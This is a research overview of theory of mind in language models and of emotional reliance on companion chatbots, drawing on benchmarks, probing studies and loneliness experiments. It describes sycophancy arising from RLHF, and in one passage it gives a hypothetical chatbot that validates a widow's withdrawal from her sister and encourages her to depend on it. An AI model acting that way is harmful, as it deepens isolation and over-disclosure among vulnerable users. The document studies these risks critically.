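# Theory of mind in language models and emotional over-reliance on chatbot companions

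## What is theory of mind, and why might it make a chatbot both kinder and riskier?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants, intends or feels. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. A shopkeeper who sees a customer patting his pockets infers that he thinks his wallet is in one of them, and waits. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers now ask the same about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Nguyen (2025) reviews their early answers in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*.

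Applied to a language model, the term "theory of mind" describes output that fits what a person believes or feels. It does not imply that the model has any inner experience.

The ability matters in practice because people now talk to chatbots about their bad nights and family quarrels. A chatbot that can tell when a user is upset can respond to the feeling as well as the question. Some researchers worry that the same ability could lead people to tell a chatbot too much, rely on it too heavily, or form a harmful attachment to it.

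### Empathy, and the mind people see in the machine

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding how another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing some of that feeling. One can occur without the other. A good con artist, for example, understands how frightened his victim is but may feel nothing himself. When researchers call a chatbot's reply empathetic, they mean that it shows an understanding of the user's feelings. They can measure how people respond to such replies without settling whether a machine can feel anything.

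Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as beliefs, feelings or consciousness, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an interpretation made by the user and distinguishes it from anthropomorphic design, the maker's decision to give a system a name, a voice, emotional language or the word "I". The paper also describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Users credited ELIZA with understanding even though it worked with superficial verbal cues.

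Fluent language makes it much harder to resist seeing a mind in a machine. Descartes thought the apt use of words was the one reliable outward sign of thought, and until recently only people could hold a long, varied and apt conversation. Now machines can too, and Freire and colleagues propose the name "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to perceive a mind behind well-formed sentences, as they see faces in clouds. Knowing that the other party is a computer may not be enough to stop it.

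In these discussions, theory of mind refers to the model's ability to infer what a user thinks or feels, while anthropomorphism refers to the user's tendency to attribute human qualities to the model. Users readily attributed such qualities to ELIZA, even though it had no theory of mind.

### Companion chatbots and how many people use them

A companion chatbot is one that someone builds or uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika's makers designed it for that purpose. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant, but it counts as a companion when a user treats it as one. SB 243, a 2025 California law, has a similar scope. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, although it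 exempts several categories of system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which users unintentionally formed a relationship with an ordinary assistant while working with it.

Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the question asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, matched to the census, before a month-long trial. It found that 33% said they had turned to AI for company, someone to talk to or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had turned to AI for these reasons, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. All the respondents had enrolled in a study that involved talking to an AI, so they may have been somewhat keener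 on it than other British adults.

For the United States, the widest figure comes from Elon University. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey in May 2026, classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". Among people under 30 the share is 36%, and among those over 65 it is 14%. But the definition is generous. Anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months qualified, and amusement was the most common of the qualifying uses:

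| Use in the past six months | Share of "companion users" | Approximate share of all adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| To entertain myself | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing my feelings | 32% | 9% |
| When I'm feeling lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The right-hand column multiplies the middle one by 27%, which brings the poll's results close to those of a survey with a much smaller headline figure. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the share of US adults who ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice at 10%, and for companionship at 4%. The match is rough because Pew asked about all adults and Elon about internet users. Still, the two surveys have nearly the same results on nearly the same questions, and most of the gap between 27% and 4% comes from differences in definition.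 Roughly one American adult in twenty, or many millions of people, uses a chatbot for company.

### How a language model learns to respond to feelings

Developers train a chatbot's model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it a huge amount of text, and it learns to predict what comes next. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network. Much of the text is about people, and in a novel or an advice column the next sentence often depends on what somebody wants or wrongly believes. Nguyen suggests that a model trained to predict such text might learn to represent mental states without anyone programming it to.

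In post-training, developers refine the model, partly through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. This is much of the reason chatbots are polite and helpful. But as Kirk and colleagues point out, the judgements come from brief, isolated exchanges, whereas users may come back every day for a year. The method is therefore biased towards answers that please on first reading, regardless of their effect on someone who uses the chatbot for months. This can encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them.

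### Street's argument, step by step

Winnie Street, a researcher at Google, connected the ability to the harm in a short workshop paper. Much of Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, is hopeful. A user who asks for help with a tax return might want an accountant, a walk-through of the form or a lesson in how taxes work, and a system that can infer which one will serve that user better. Street expects gains in teaching, elderly care and psychological support for the same reason. The worry takes up only a few paragraphs, which run roughly as follows:

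1. **The model infers the user's state.** It has only words to go on, without a face or a tone of voice, so it will sometimes be wrong.
2. **It answers more empathetically.** It may change its tone, becoming gentler with someone in distress, or change what it includes and leaves out.
3. **The user feels safe and understood.** Street calls this psychological safety, which is roughly the sense that one can speak freely without paying for it.
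4. **The user discloses more, relies more and bonds more.** Self-disclosure means telling another party personal thoughts, feelings or facts. Reliance here is emotional: the user comes to count on the chatbot for comfort.
5. **In some cases harm follows.** Over-disclosure exposes people to breaches of privacy, and through them to financial loss or discrimination. Over-reliance, meaning reliance that costs more than it gives, draws attention away from other people and narrows the user's sources of information, which leaves the user easier to mislead. And a bond with a chatbot lacks the surroundings that keep most human relationships in check, such as mutual friends and shared social norms.

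Street consistently writes that empathetic behaviour "may" have these effects. Most people who feel understood by a chatbot could stop at step 3, or go on to step 4 and be glad they did.

### One message, two endings

Hanna, a hypothetical chatbot user, is sixty-one, and her husband died in the spring. At eleven on a Sunday night she types, "Made far too much soup again. Silly, really. I still cook for two."

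The chatbot infers that somebody used to eat the other half, that "silly" covers some embarrassment, and that at this hour Hanna would rather have company than storage advice (step 1). A system that responded only to her words would offer tips on freezing soup. The inference could easily be wrong, and condolences would be badly misplaced if the missing diner were a son who had just left for university. So the chatbot replies that cooking for two is a hard habit to lose, and asks who the second bowl was for (step 2). Hanna feels that she has an attentive listener who won't change the subject (step 3). She writes about her husband for an hour, including his last weeks in hospital, which she has never described to her sister. She returns to the chatbot the next evening (step 4).

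Nothing has gone wrong so far. It may have been the best conversation of her week.

In the helpful continuation, the chatbot notices that Hanna mentions her sister in nearly every message. It asks whether her sister knows about the soup and offers to help Hanna tell her. Hanna messages her sister, who comes to dinner on Thursday. Hanna still talks to the chatbot now and then, mostly about recipes.

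In the harmful case, Hanna mentions that she doesn't feel up to accepting her sister's invitation to visit. The chatbot correctly infers that she wants permission to stay home. It replies that she is right to protect her energy, that it treasures their evenings together, and that it will always be there. By November she has turned down three more invitations, and she is miserable on nights when the service is down. She has also typed her own diagnosis and the amount of her husband's life insurance into an app whose privacy policy she never opened (step 5).

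The inferences are equally accurate in both versions, but one reply serves Hanna's wish that evening and the other serves her life over the coming year. Street describes this conflict in general terms, with the example of a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for the community but enjoys answers that never challenge a political bias. Being able to predict how a reply will make someone feel helps a model give pleasing answers and useful ones equally, so greater accuracy alone will not push it towards either.

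But a much cruder program that answered every message with "that sounds hard, tell me more" might also have kept Hanna typing.

### What Street could support in 2024

Street's best evidence came from psychology and neuroscience studies of people, which link theory of mind to cognitive empathy. People who do better on theory-of-mind tests also tend to keep up more close relationships. It is reasonable to expect something similar when one party is a machine, but that is an extrapolation.

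For the machine's part in steps 1 and 2, Street cites mixed but improving test results, with some models matching or beating people on some tasks. Answering test questions is different from tracking a user's mood in an ordinary chat and adjusting to it. Street lists as research questions whether models infer users' goals from their apparent inner states and whether they adapt their tone or content accordingly.

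Street supported steps 3 and 4 with a single citation, a 2021 catalogue of possible harms from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. The catalogue offers informed predictions, and Street did not present it as more than that. For step 5, Street cited one case, the suicide of a Belgian man after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Street's list of questions for research also included whether over-disclosure, over-reliance and unhealthy relationships really occur, and how often.

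The feeling in step 3, at least, is now common among companion users. In the Elon survey, 43% of them agreed that AI "understands me as a person", and 39% agreed that it understands them better than most people do. We can't tell from these figures what produced the feeling.

Street gives two different accounts of the cause. In the paper's main argument, people disclose and become attached because the system behaves empathetically. In its list of research questions, the same three outcomes are treated as effects of anthropomorphism. Street links the two by suggesting that a user who thinks "it knows I'm sad" has already attributed a mind to the machine. The link is plausible, but the two accounts call for different remedies. If the model's skill causes the harm, developers should worry more as that skill improves. If the user's belief causes it, a clumsy but charming system could be just as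 dangerous, and a highly perceptive one that was never presented as a friend might be fairly safe. The first account also requires models to be good at step 1 with real users, and Street had only test scores as evidence of that.

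## How well can language models tell what a user thinks and feels?

Most of the tests behind the scores that Street cited descend from a short story about a boy and his chocolate.

### The false-belief test

Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green one. Where will Maxi look for it when he comes back?

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test in which a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he thinks the chocolate is still there. Most three-year-olds say green, because that is where they know it is. A child who only keeps track of the chocolate therefore gets the answer wrong. Children usually learn to pass the test between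 the ages of four and six. In a well-known later version, the Sally-Anne task, a girl called Sally doesn't know that her marble has been moved.

In another story of this kind, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the label. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn, so she should no longer believe the label. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, passed the original test but often still gave the original answer to changed versions like this one.

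Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review two explanations for the errors. One is that the model's training text contained so many false-belief stories that it reproduced their usual ending. The other comes from a 2025 analysis by Pi and colleagues, who attribute many of the errors to a gap in the model's knowledge. A system that has only read about transparent plastic may not infer that people can see through it. When Pi and colleagues stated in the story that people could see through the bag, many of the errors disappeared.

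Either way, the model responded to the usual version of the story instead of the version it was given. A chatbot that did this with Hanna's message about cooking for two would happen to be right, but it would misread the same words from someone who wasn't bereaved.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

The early results looked impressive, and researchers immediately argued about them. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study write forty new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old. James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a battery of tests designed for people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony, but the tests came from published work that was probably in its training text. When another group wrote new questions, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points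 below people.

Street and colleagues tested higher-order theory of mind, or beliefs about beliefs, as in "Anna thinks that Ben hopes that Carla knows". GPT-4 performed at the level of adults, and according to Nguyen, models could outperform people on sixth-order questions. Most people lose track of such a sentence well before the sixth verb. A chatbot talking with a grieving user needs to follow only one or two levels, so the result is better evidence that models can handle nested sentences than that they would be useful confidants.

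Other researchers looked for stories that models would fail. One group generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects in many combinations, and selected hard ones. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) recount in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on these stories. They add that adults sometimes fail altered versions too. Because the stories were chosen for their difficulty, the score doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, but it does show that GPT-4o's success depended on how the story was built.

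Model size also matters. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 downloadable models, most of them small. Only 14 responded reliably to whether a character had seen an object move. The best model was 74.5% accurate, compared with 82.7% for people. A companion app could well run a model this small to save on computing.

### Where models stand in 2026

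*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a newer kind of test that avoids familiar stories. In its text game, players watch objects go into a bag, a box and a basket while people come and go. One player will later have to name what a container holds, and a correct answer earns the team a point. Before that, the model can tell someone what is in the container or ask someone else, either of which loses the team half a point, or it can do nothing without losing points. The model should tell a teammate who was out of the room when an object moved, but telling one who saw the move wastes half a point.

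Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a game. Without writing out any reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect. The ten human players came from online groups devoted to AI alignment, so their results show that people can play the game but are weak evidence of how well the average person would do.

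The game stayed hard when the model's own character had left the room before the end and the right move was to ask a teammate what had happened since. Without written reasoning, no model did this noticeably better than chance. A chatbot is always in that position with a user, because it has missed nearly everything in her day, and often the best thing it can do is ask. Written reasoning largely fixes the problem in the strongest models, but a companion that has to reply within a second or two may not have time for it.

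### Answering questions and acting on the answers

Ackerman scored what the models did, whereas most earlier tests scored their answers to questions about somebody's mind. Answering such questions correctly is called literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind means acting in a way that fits the other person's mental state.

Suppose a researcher shows a model Hanna's message about the soup and asks how the writer feels. The model answers, "Lonely, and a little embarrassed," which is a literal success. In a separate chat, Hanna sends the same message herself, and the same model replies with four tips for freezing soup. This is a functional failure, because the model can describe her feelings when asked but doesn't take them into account in its reply. Most people who notice that a friend is lonely let it affect what they say next, so psychologists rarely need to test people for the two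 abilities separately.

The distinction comes from Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), who found it by accident and describe it in *Position*. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. When asked to predict that move, Llama 2 70B was right 96.8% of the time, but it hardly changed its own play to beat it. The researchers measured this as regret, the score of the best possible response minus the model's score. Llama 2 70B's regret was 0.97 per round, compared with 0 for perfect play and 1 for random play.

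Newer models still show a milder form of this gap. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who lack some piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the first kind of question correctly, 64.4% of the second and 40.0% of the third. Guessing would give 50%. On the third kind, the model tended to blame people for ignoring things they couldn't have known, which is the same mistake three-year-olds make in the chocolate test.

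The mistake could matter in an emotional conversation. Someone who teased a friend and learned the next day that he was seriously ill may need to hear that she couldn't have known. A model that judges her the way GPT-5 judged Mary might agree that the joke was cruel.

Gu and colleagues found that models did much better when reminded of their own earlier answer about what a character knew. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but still reached only 42.2% on judgements. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. Asking the model to think step by step helped somewhat, but its reasoning could still overlook what a character didn't know. In one story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that her neighbour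 would keep away and call animal control, even though the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in small models. Llama 3.1 8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, so much of the failure comes from the model not using information it can already supply. Gu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same stories and reported 88.1% and 38.5%. These differences of about ten points are presumably due to how each laboratory prompts and scores, so all such figures are best read as approximate.

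In games, a model has to choose its own moves rather than answer a question about what Mary will do, and the newest models do better there. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, against a computer program playing an employer who decides whether to inspect. The program adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so playing well required thinking about how one's own choices looked to the employer. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round when asked only for a move and 27.8 when asked to predict the employer's choice first. GPT-5 did about as well as people without that prompt, and it did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

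Cooperation is closer to what a companion does, and models' performance at it is more uneven. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), a group at Google that includes Street, asked pairs of models to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a chef and a surgeon might have to choose among "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". If each knows the other's job, both should pick "knife", since it fits both jobs. If only the chef knows, the chef should pick "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of kitchens. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly in both situations. When only one player knew the other's job, most of the other 13 models coordinated just 20% to 30% of the time, often because they treated their own knowledge as shared. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it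 to think about the other player. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it had written the word lists.

### A test from emotional-support conversations

None of those games involves anyone in distress. The most useful evidence on people in distress comes from *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), a test built from real conversations between people, including chats in which one person gave another emotional support. The models read a passage of about 200 words and chose among four descriptions of what the speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, and how far the speaker trusted the other person.

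Strong models were very good at reading emotions. GPT-5 identified the right emotion 98.9% of the time across all the conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro did so every time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.1%, which is close to guessing. Most of the leading models were less accurate on trust than on emotion. GPT-5 scored 84.2% on trust and GPT-4.1 scored 78.1%. This is a notable weakness for a companion, because trust is the part of the test that concerns how the speaker regards the other party in the conversation.

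The near-perfect scores need some discounting because GPT-4o drafted the descriptions, including the correct ones, and human checkers then approved them. A high score therefore means that a model's answers match GPT-4o's interpretations, which the checkers found acceptable. Nobody asked the original speakers what they had felt. The comparison with ordinary people doesn't help much either, because crowd workers scored 24% on the emotional-support chats, no better than chance. Yadav and colleagues attribute this partly to wandering attention.

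The researchers then gave each model only the list of the speaker's mental states, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations came next. They call this functional theory of mind, although the model is again choosing an answer rather than talking to anyone. In the hard version all four continuations were similar, while in the easy version the wrong ones came from unrelated conversations. The table covers only the emotional-support chats, and guessing would give 25% in every column.

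| Model | Infers the mental state | Picks the continuation (hard) | Picks the continuation (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 29% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 16% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98% | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 17% | 67% |

Yadav and colleagues believe most models have a deep deficit, and take Gemini 3 Pro as proof that it can be overcome. The task is solvable. On a sample of 20 items from counselling sessions, a professional counsellor got every one right, while a second expert and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. But scores of 16% and 12% are well below what guessing would produce, which means that something about the wrong answers led the models to choose them. GPT-4o wrote those wrong answers, and Yadav and colleagues concede that traces of its style may remain. Human checkers also disagreed so often about the continuations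 that the researchers dropped almost half of the items.

The test also differs from a real chat, in which the model can see the conversation. Scores rose steadily as the researchers restored the conversation, so the 16% doesn't mean that GPT-5 would respond badly to an upset user five times out of six. It suggests that much of a model's skill at continuing a sad conversation may come from the words and the topic, and little from working out what the speaker thinks or feels. Gemini 3 Pro may be different, but Google withdrew it in March 2026 in favour of a successor, so the test would be hard to repeat.

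### Evidence from inside the networks

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether it keeps track of mental states. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many stories and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that uses them to predict one fact, such as whether Maxi believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

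In 2024, two groups used probes to look for characters' beliefs in language models' activations, and Nguyen summarises their results. The probes could recover both what a character believed and what was true in the story, even when the two differed. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the model's answers to false-belief questions changed substantially. This suggests that the model uses the information, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The probes gave clearer readings on larger models and on those with further training, though even a tiny model represented the facts of the story accurately.

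Yida Chen and colleagues trained other probes to recover a user's traits, such as age and education, from a model's activations during a chat. The probes were nearly perfect on the kind of conversation used to develop them and averaged 80% accuracy on conversations with real people. Accuracy rose as the conversations went on. The model can infer these traits even if the user never states them and nobody instructs it to, which has consequences for privacy. These results are good evidence that a chatbot forms a user model, an internal representation of the person it is talking to. But traits like age stay fixed during a conversation, so the results don't show how well a model tracks a user's mood, which may change several times.

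In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues tested whether any of this machinery is specific to minds. They compared three kinds of problem in a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, with some checks in a second model. In the first, a character has an outdated belief. In the second, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. In the third, a few lines of computer code copy a list and then alter the original, leaving the copy out of date. The photograph and the copied list involve no mind, but they preserve an earlier state of things, much as Maxi's belief does.

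The researchers copied the output of one small component at a time from one problem into another and measured how far the answer shifted. One set of components, in the middle layers, signalled whether there was a mismatch between the old state and the present one. A later set retrieved the matching answer. The mismatch components were largely the same in all three tasks. When the researchers extracted the mismatch signal from the photograph problems and added it to the belief stories, it shifted the model's answers at least as strongly as the belief stories' own signal did. Transfer to the code problems was much weaker, at a little over a third of the full effect.

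So the model solves a classic test of theory of mind partly with a general mechanism for detecting out-of-date records. People seem to do it differently, since one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism just for beliefs. If the general mechanism gives the right answer, it serves a user as well as any other would. But the finding weakens the case for treating the false-belief test as a measure of social understanding in general, because a component that detects out-of-date records may be no use for noticing grief.

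There is much less evidence on whether models can tell what a user feels than on whether they can tell what a user thinks. Anthropic reported finding internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that the model has "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt this in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, partly because the patterns in Claude are consistent and distinct, while the brain activity behind a human emotion varies from one occasion to the next. This dispute is about the model's own states, not the user's. To know whether such patterns help a model read a user, researchers would have to show that the pattern for sadness responds when a real person is sad and hasn't said so.

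### From test stories to a live user

Test stories contain the information a model needs to answer the question. The narrator of the Pringles story mentions the mould in the first sentence, and everything else in the story matters to the answer. A real user may leave out the important part or mention it forty messages later. She may say she is fine because she is tired of the subject. She may also be wrong about her own feelings, and a conversation has no narrator to state what they are.

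Even with complete stories, models do worse when they have to find the relevant mental states themselves. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 895 short stories. When given a list of the characters' beliefs, the best model classified them with 86% accuracy, for example by whether each belief was true and who else shared it. When the models had to draw up the list themselves, as a chatbot would have to do for its user, the best score was 62% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented beliefs. The models had most trouble working out which character knew what.

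Small changes in wording can also mislead both people and models. Trott and colleagues found that both were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when a passage included "John thinks the book is in the" than when it included "John looks for the book in the", although the facts were the same. Users choose their words far less carefully than researchers writing test passages do.

A chatbot in a live conversation has a great advantage over one taking a test because it can ask the user questions. If it wrongly assumes that a user is bereaved, she will correct it in her next message, and a system with memory can keep the correction. Over months, it may collect more information about her than any test story contains. It is unclear whether this makes its inferences about her more accurate or only more confident. The passages in Yadav and colleagues' test are only about five turns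 long, and Chen and colleagues tracked fixed traits instead of feelings. Researchers could test this directly by asking users at intervals how they feel and comparing their answers with the model's inferences. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind that follows people through weeks of ordinary use.

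## Does an empathetic chatbot help the people who talk to it?

A chatbot can help someone without understanding her perfectly. Someone who is upset at two in the morning may have nobody to call, or nobody she is willing to wake. A chatbot answers in seconds and doesn't tire of hearing about the same problem night after night. Nurses and crisis-line volunteers, by contrast, burn out, and most people sympathise more readily with those close to them than with strangers. Many companion apps offer basic conversation for free, so they can also reach people who live far from help or can't easily leave the house. If a few minutes of chat made such people feel less alone, the small benefit to each would add up to a large one.

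Many users report that it does. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, collected 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika and found that 19.5% mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's reviews. Reviewers who mentioned it gave Replika 4.7 stars on average, while the others gave it 4.0. But people who were disappointed with the app may have stopped using it without writing a review, and lonely people may give higher ratings in general. So the researchers also ran experiments on people who hadn't sought out a companion.

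### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

In one experiment, online participants spent 15 minutes sitting alone without any device, watching YouTube, chatting with another participant, or chatting with "Jessie", a cheerful chatbot built on GPT-3. A fifth group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them Jessie was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
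|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and his co-authors conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. With groups this small, the true difference between the two could be several points in either direction, and the chatbot's lead over YouTube could be chance. The top row covers only the 37% of its group who believed the cover story, so we can't tell from it how much the belief added. The bottom row shows that fifteen minutes of silence made people lonelier, which matters for anyone whose alternative to a chatbot is being alone.

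The participants got more from the chatbot than they had expected. In a preliminary survey, the researchers asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, and none mentioned an AI companion.

A later experiment with 1,381 people is stronger evidence. Each person talked for 15 minutes to GPT-4, which had one of three sets of instructions. As Jessie, it was caring and friendly. As an assistant, it would help with any topic, but in formal, unemotional language. The third version would only do arithmetic, convert units and help with grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant. It hardly changed with the third version, so Jessie's advantage can't have come from the limited chatbot making people lonelier by boring or irritating them.

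Participants also rated how much they felt heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited version 12. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. Feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of Jessie's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant. How competent the chatbot seemed, for example at keeping track of the conversation, accounted for less.

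A known weakness of this kind of analysis is that the researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot but couldn't assign anyone to feel heard. Jessie may have cheered people up just by being better company than an assistant that displayed "Processing your request, please wait", and people in a better mood may then have rated it higher for listening. The experiment does show that a capable model isn't enough. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4, so they had the same underlying ability to infer what a user felt, yet the instruction to be warm roughly quadrupled the relief.

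The opening questionnaire might have made people think about loneliness, so the researchers ran a final experiment that asked about it only afterwards. Jessie's users averaged 26 points for loneliness, and users of the limited chatbot averaged 37. The version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that self-disclosure and distraction alone don't explain the benefit. The chatbot did better than journaling, which lets people disclose, and YouTube, which distracts them, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's account of a seminar that De Freitas gave there.

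### A week of conversations

In the longer study, people talked for 15 minutes a day over seven days to a version of Jessie that could remember earlier chats. A comparison group only reported their loneliness, once a day. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the chatbot, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after. It fell after every daily session, most sharply on the first day.

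The six-point drop in loneliness after each conversation mostly wore off by the next day, so the relief didn't build up. Loneliness did fall gradually over the week, but at about the same rate among people who had no chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the daily check-ins themselves felt supportive. Chatbot users were clearly less lonely after their conversation than the comparison group on four of the seven days, and on the other three the difference was too small to be sure of.

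The abstract of the 2024 draft described an AI companion that "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The published abstract instead describes "momentary reductions", which fits the data better.

### How AI replies compare with human ones

If much of the benefit comes from feeling heard, it matters how well chatbots can make people feel that way. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. In two of the experiments, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. When raters didn't know who had written what, they scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than the volunteers' on a five-point scale of compassion. GPT-4's lead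 was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

This result doesn't quite show that a chatbot can beat experts at their own job. Crisis volunteers train for phone calls, where a pause or a tone of voice can help a great deal, but in this test they wrote a single message to a fictional stranger. Only five volunteers took part. The raters were also bystanders, and a reply that seems compassionate to them may do little for the person in trouble.

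Studies of the recipients themselves point the same way, though less strongly. For *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation of their own and sent each a reply. They report that AI-written replies made recipients feel more heard than human ones. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* that the recipients also rated the AI's replies as more accurate. This is useful evidence on how well models understand real users, because the person judging each reply had lived through the situation.

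Wenger and colleagues asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose, for each one, whether to get a reply from a person or from ChatGPT. People chose a human 58% of the time. The researchers then sent replies to some of these situations, labelled as human or AI. Participants rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said they felt more heard, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. In three earlier experiments with imagined situations, people also chose human replies more often but rated AI replies more highly.

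Some of the AI's advantage may come from letting people choose, since they could send ChatGPT the problems they thought would suit it. The human writers were also strangers recruited online, so Wenger and colleagues didn't compare ChatGPT with a sister or an old friend, whose message might mean far more even if it were clumsier.

### What changes when people know that a machine wrote the reply

People usually think less of a reply when they know it came from AI. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study, honest labels cut GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers from 0.83 points to 0.38. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this most directly, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it.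 Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect was weaker when they suspected that the human had used AI to help.

The label affected some kinds of reply much more than others. In one set of studies, the AI's replies emphasised understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person's welfare. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies emphasising understanding scored almost the same under either label. The other replies scored lower when people thought a machine had written them. Some participants were willing to wait for a human to read their story even though they would get no reply.

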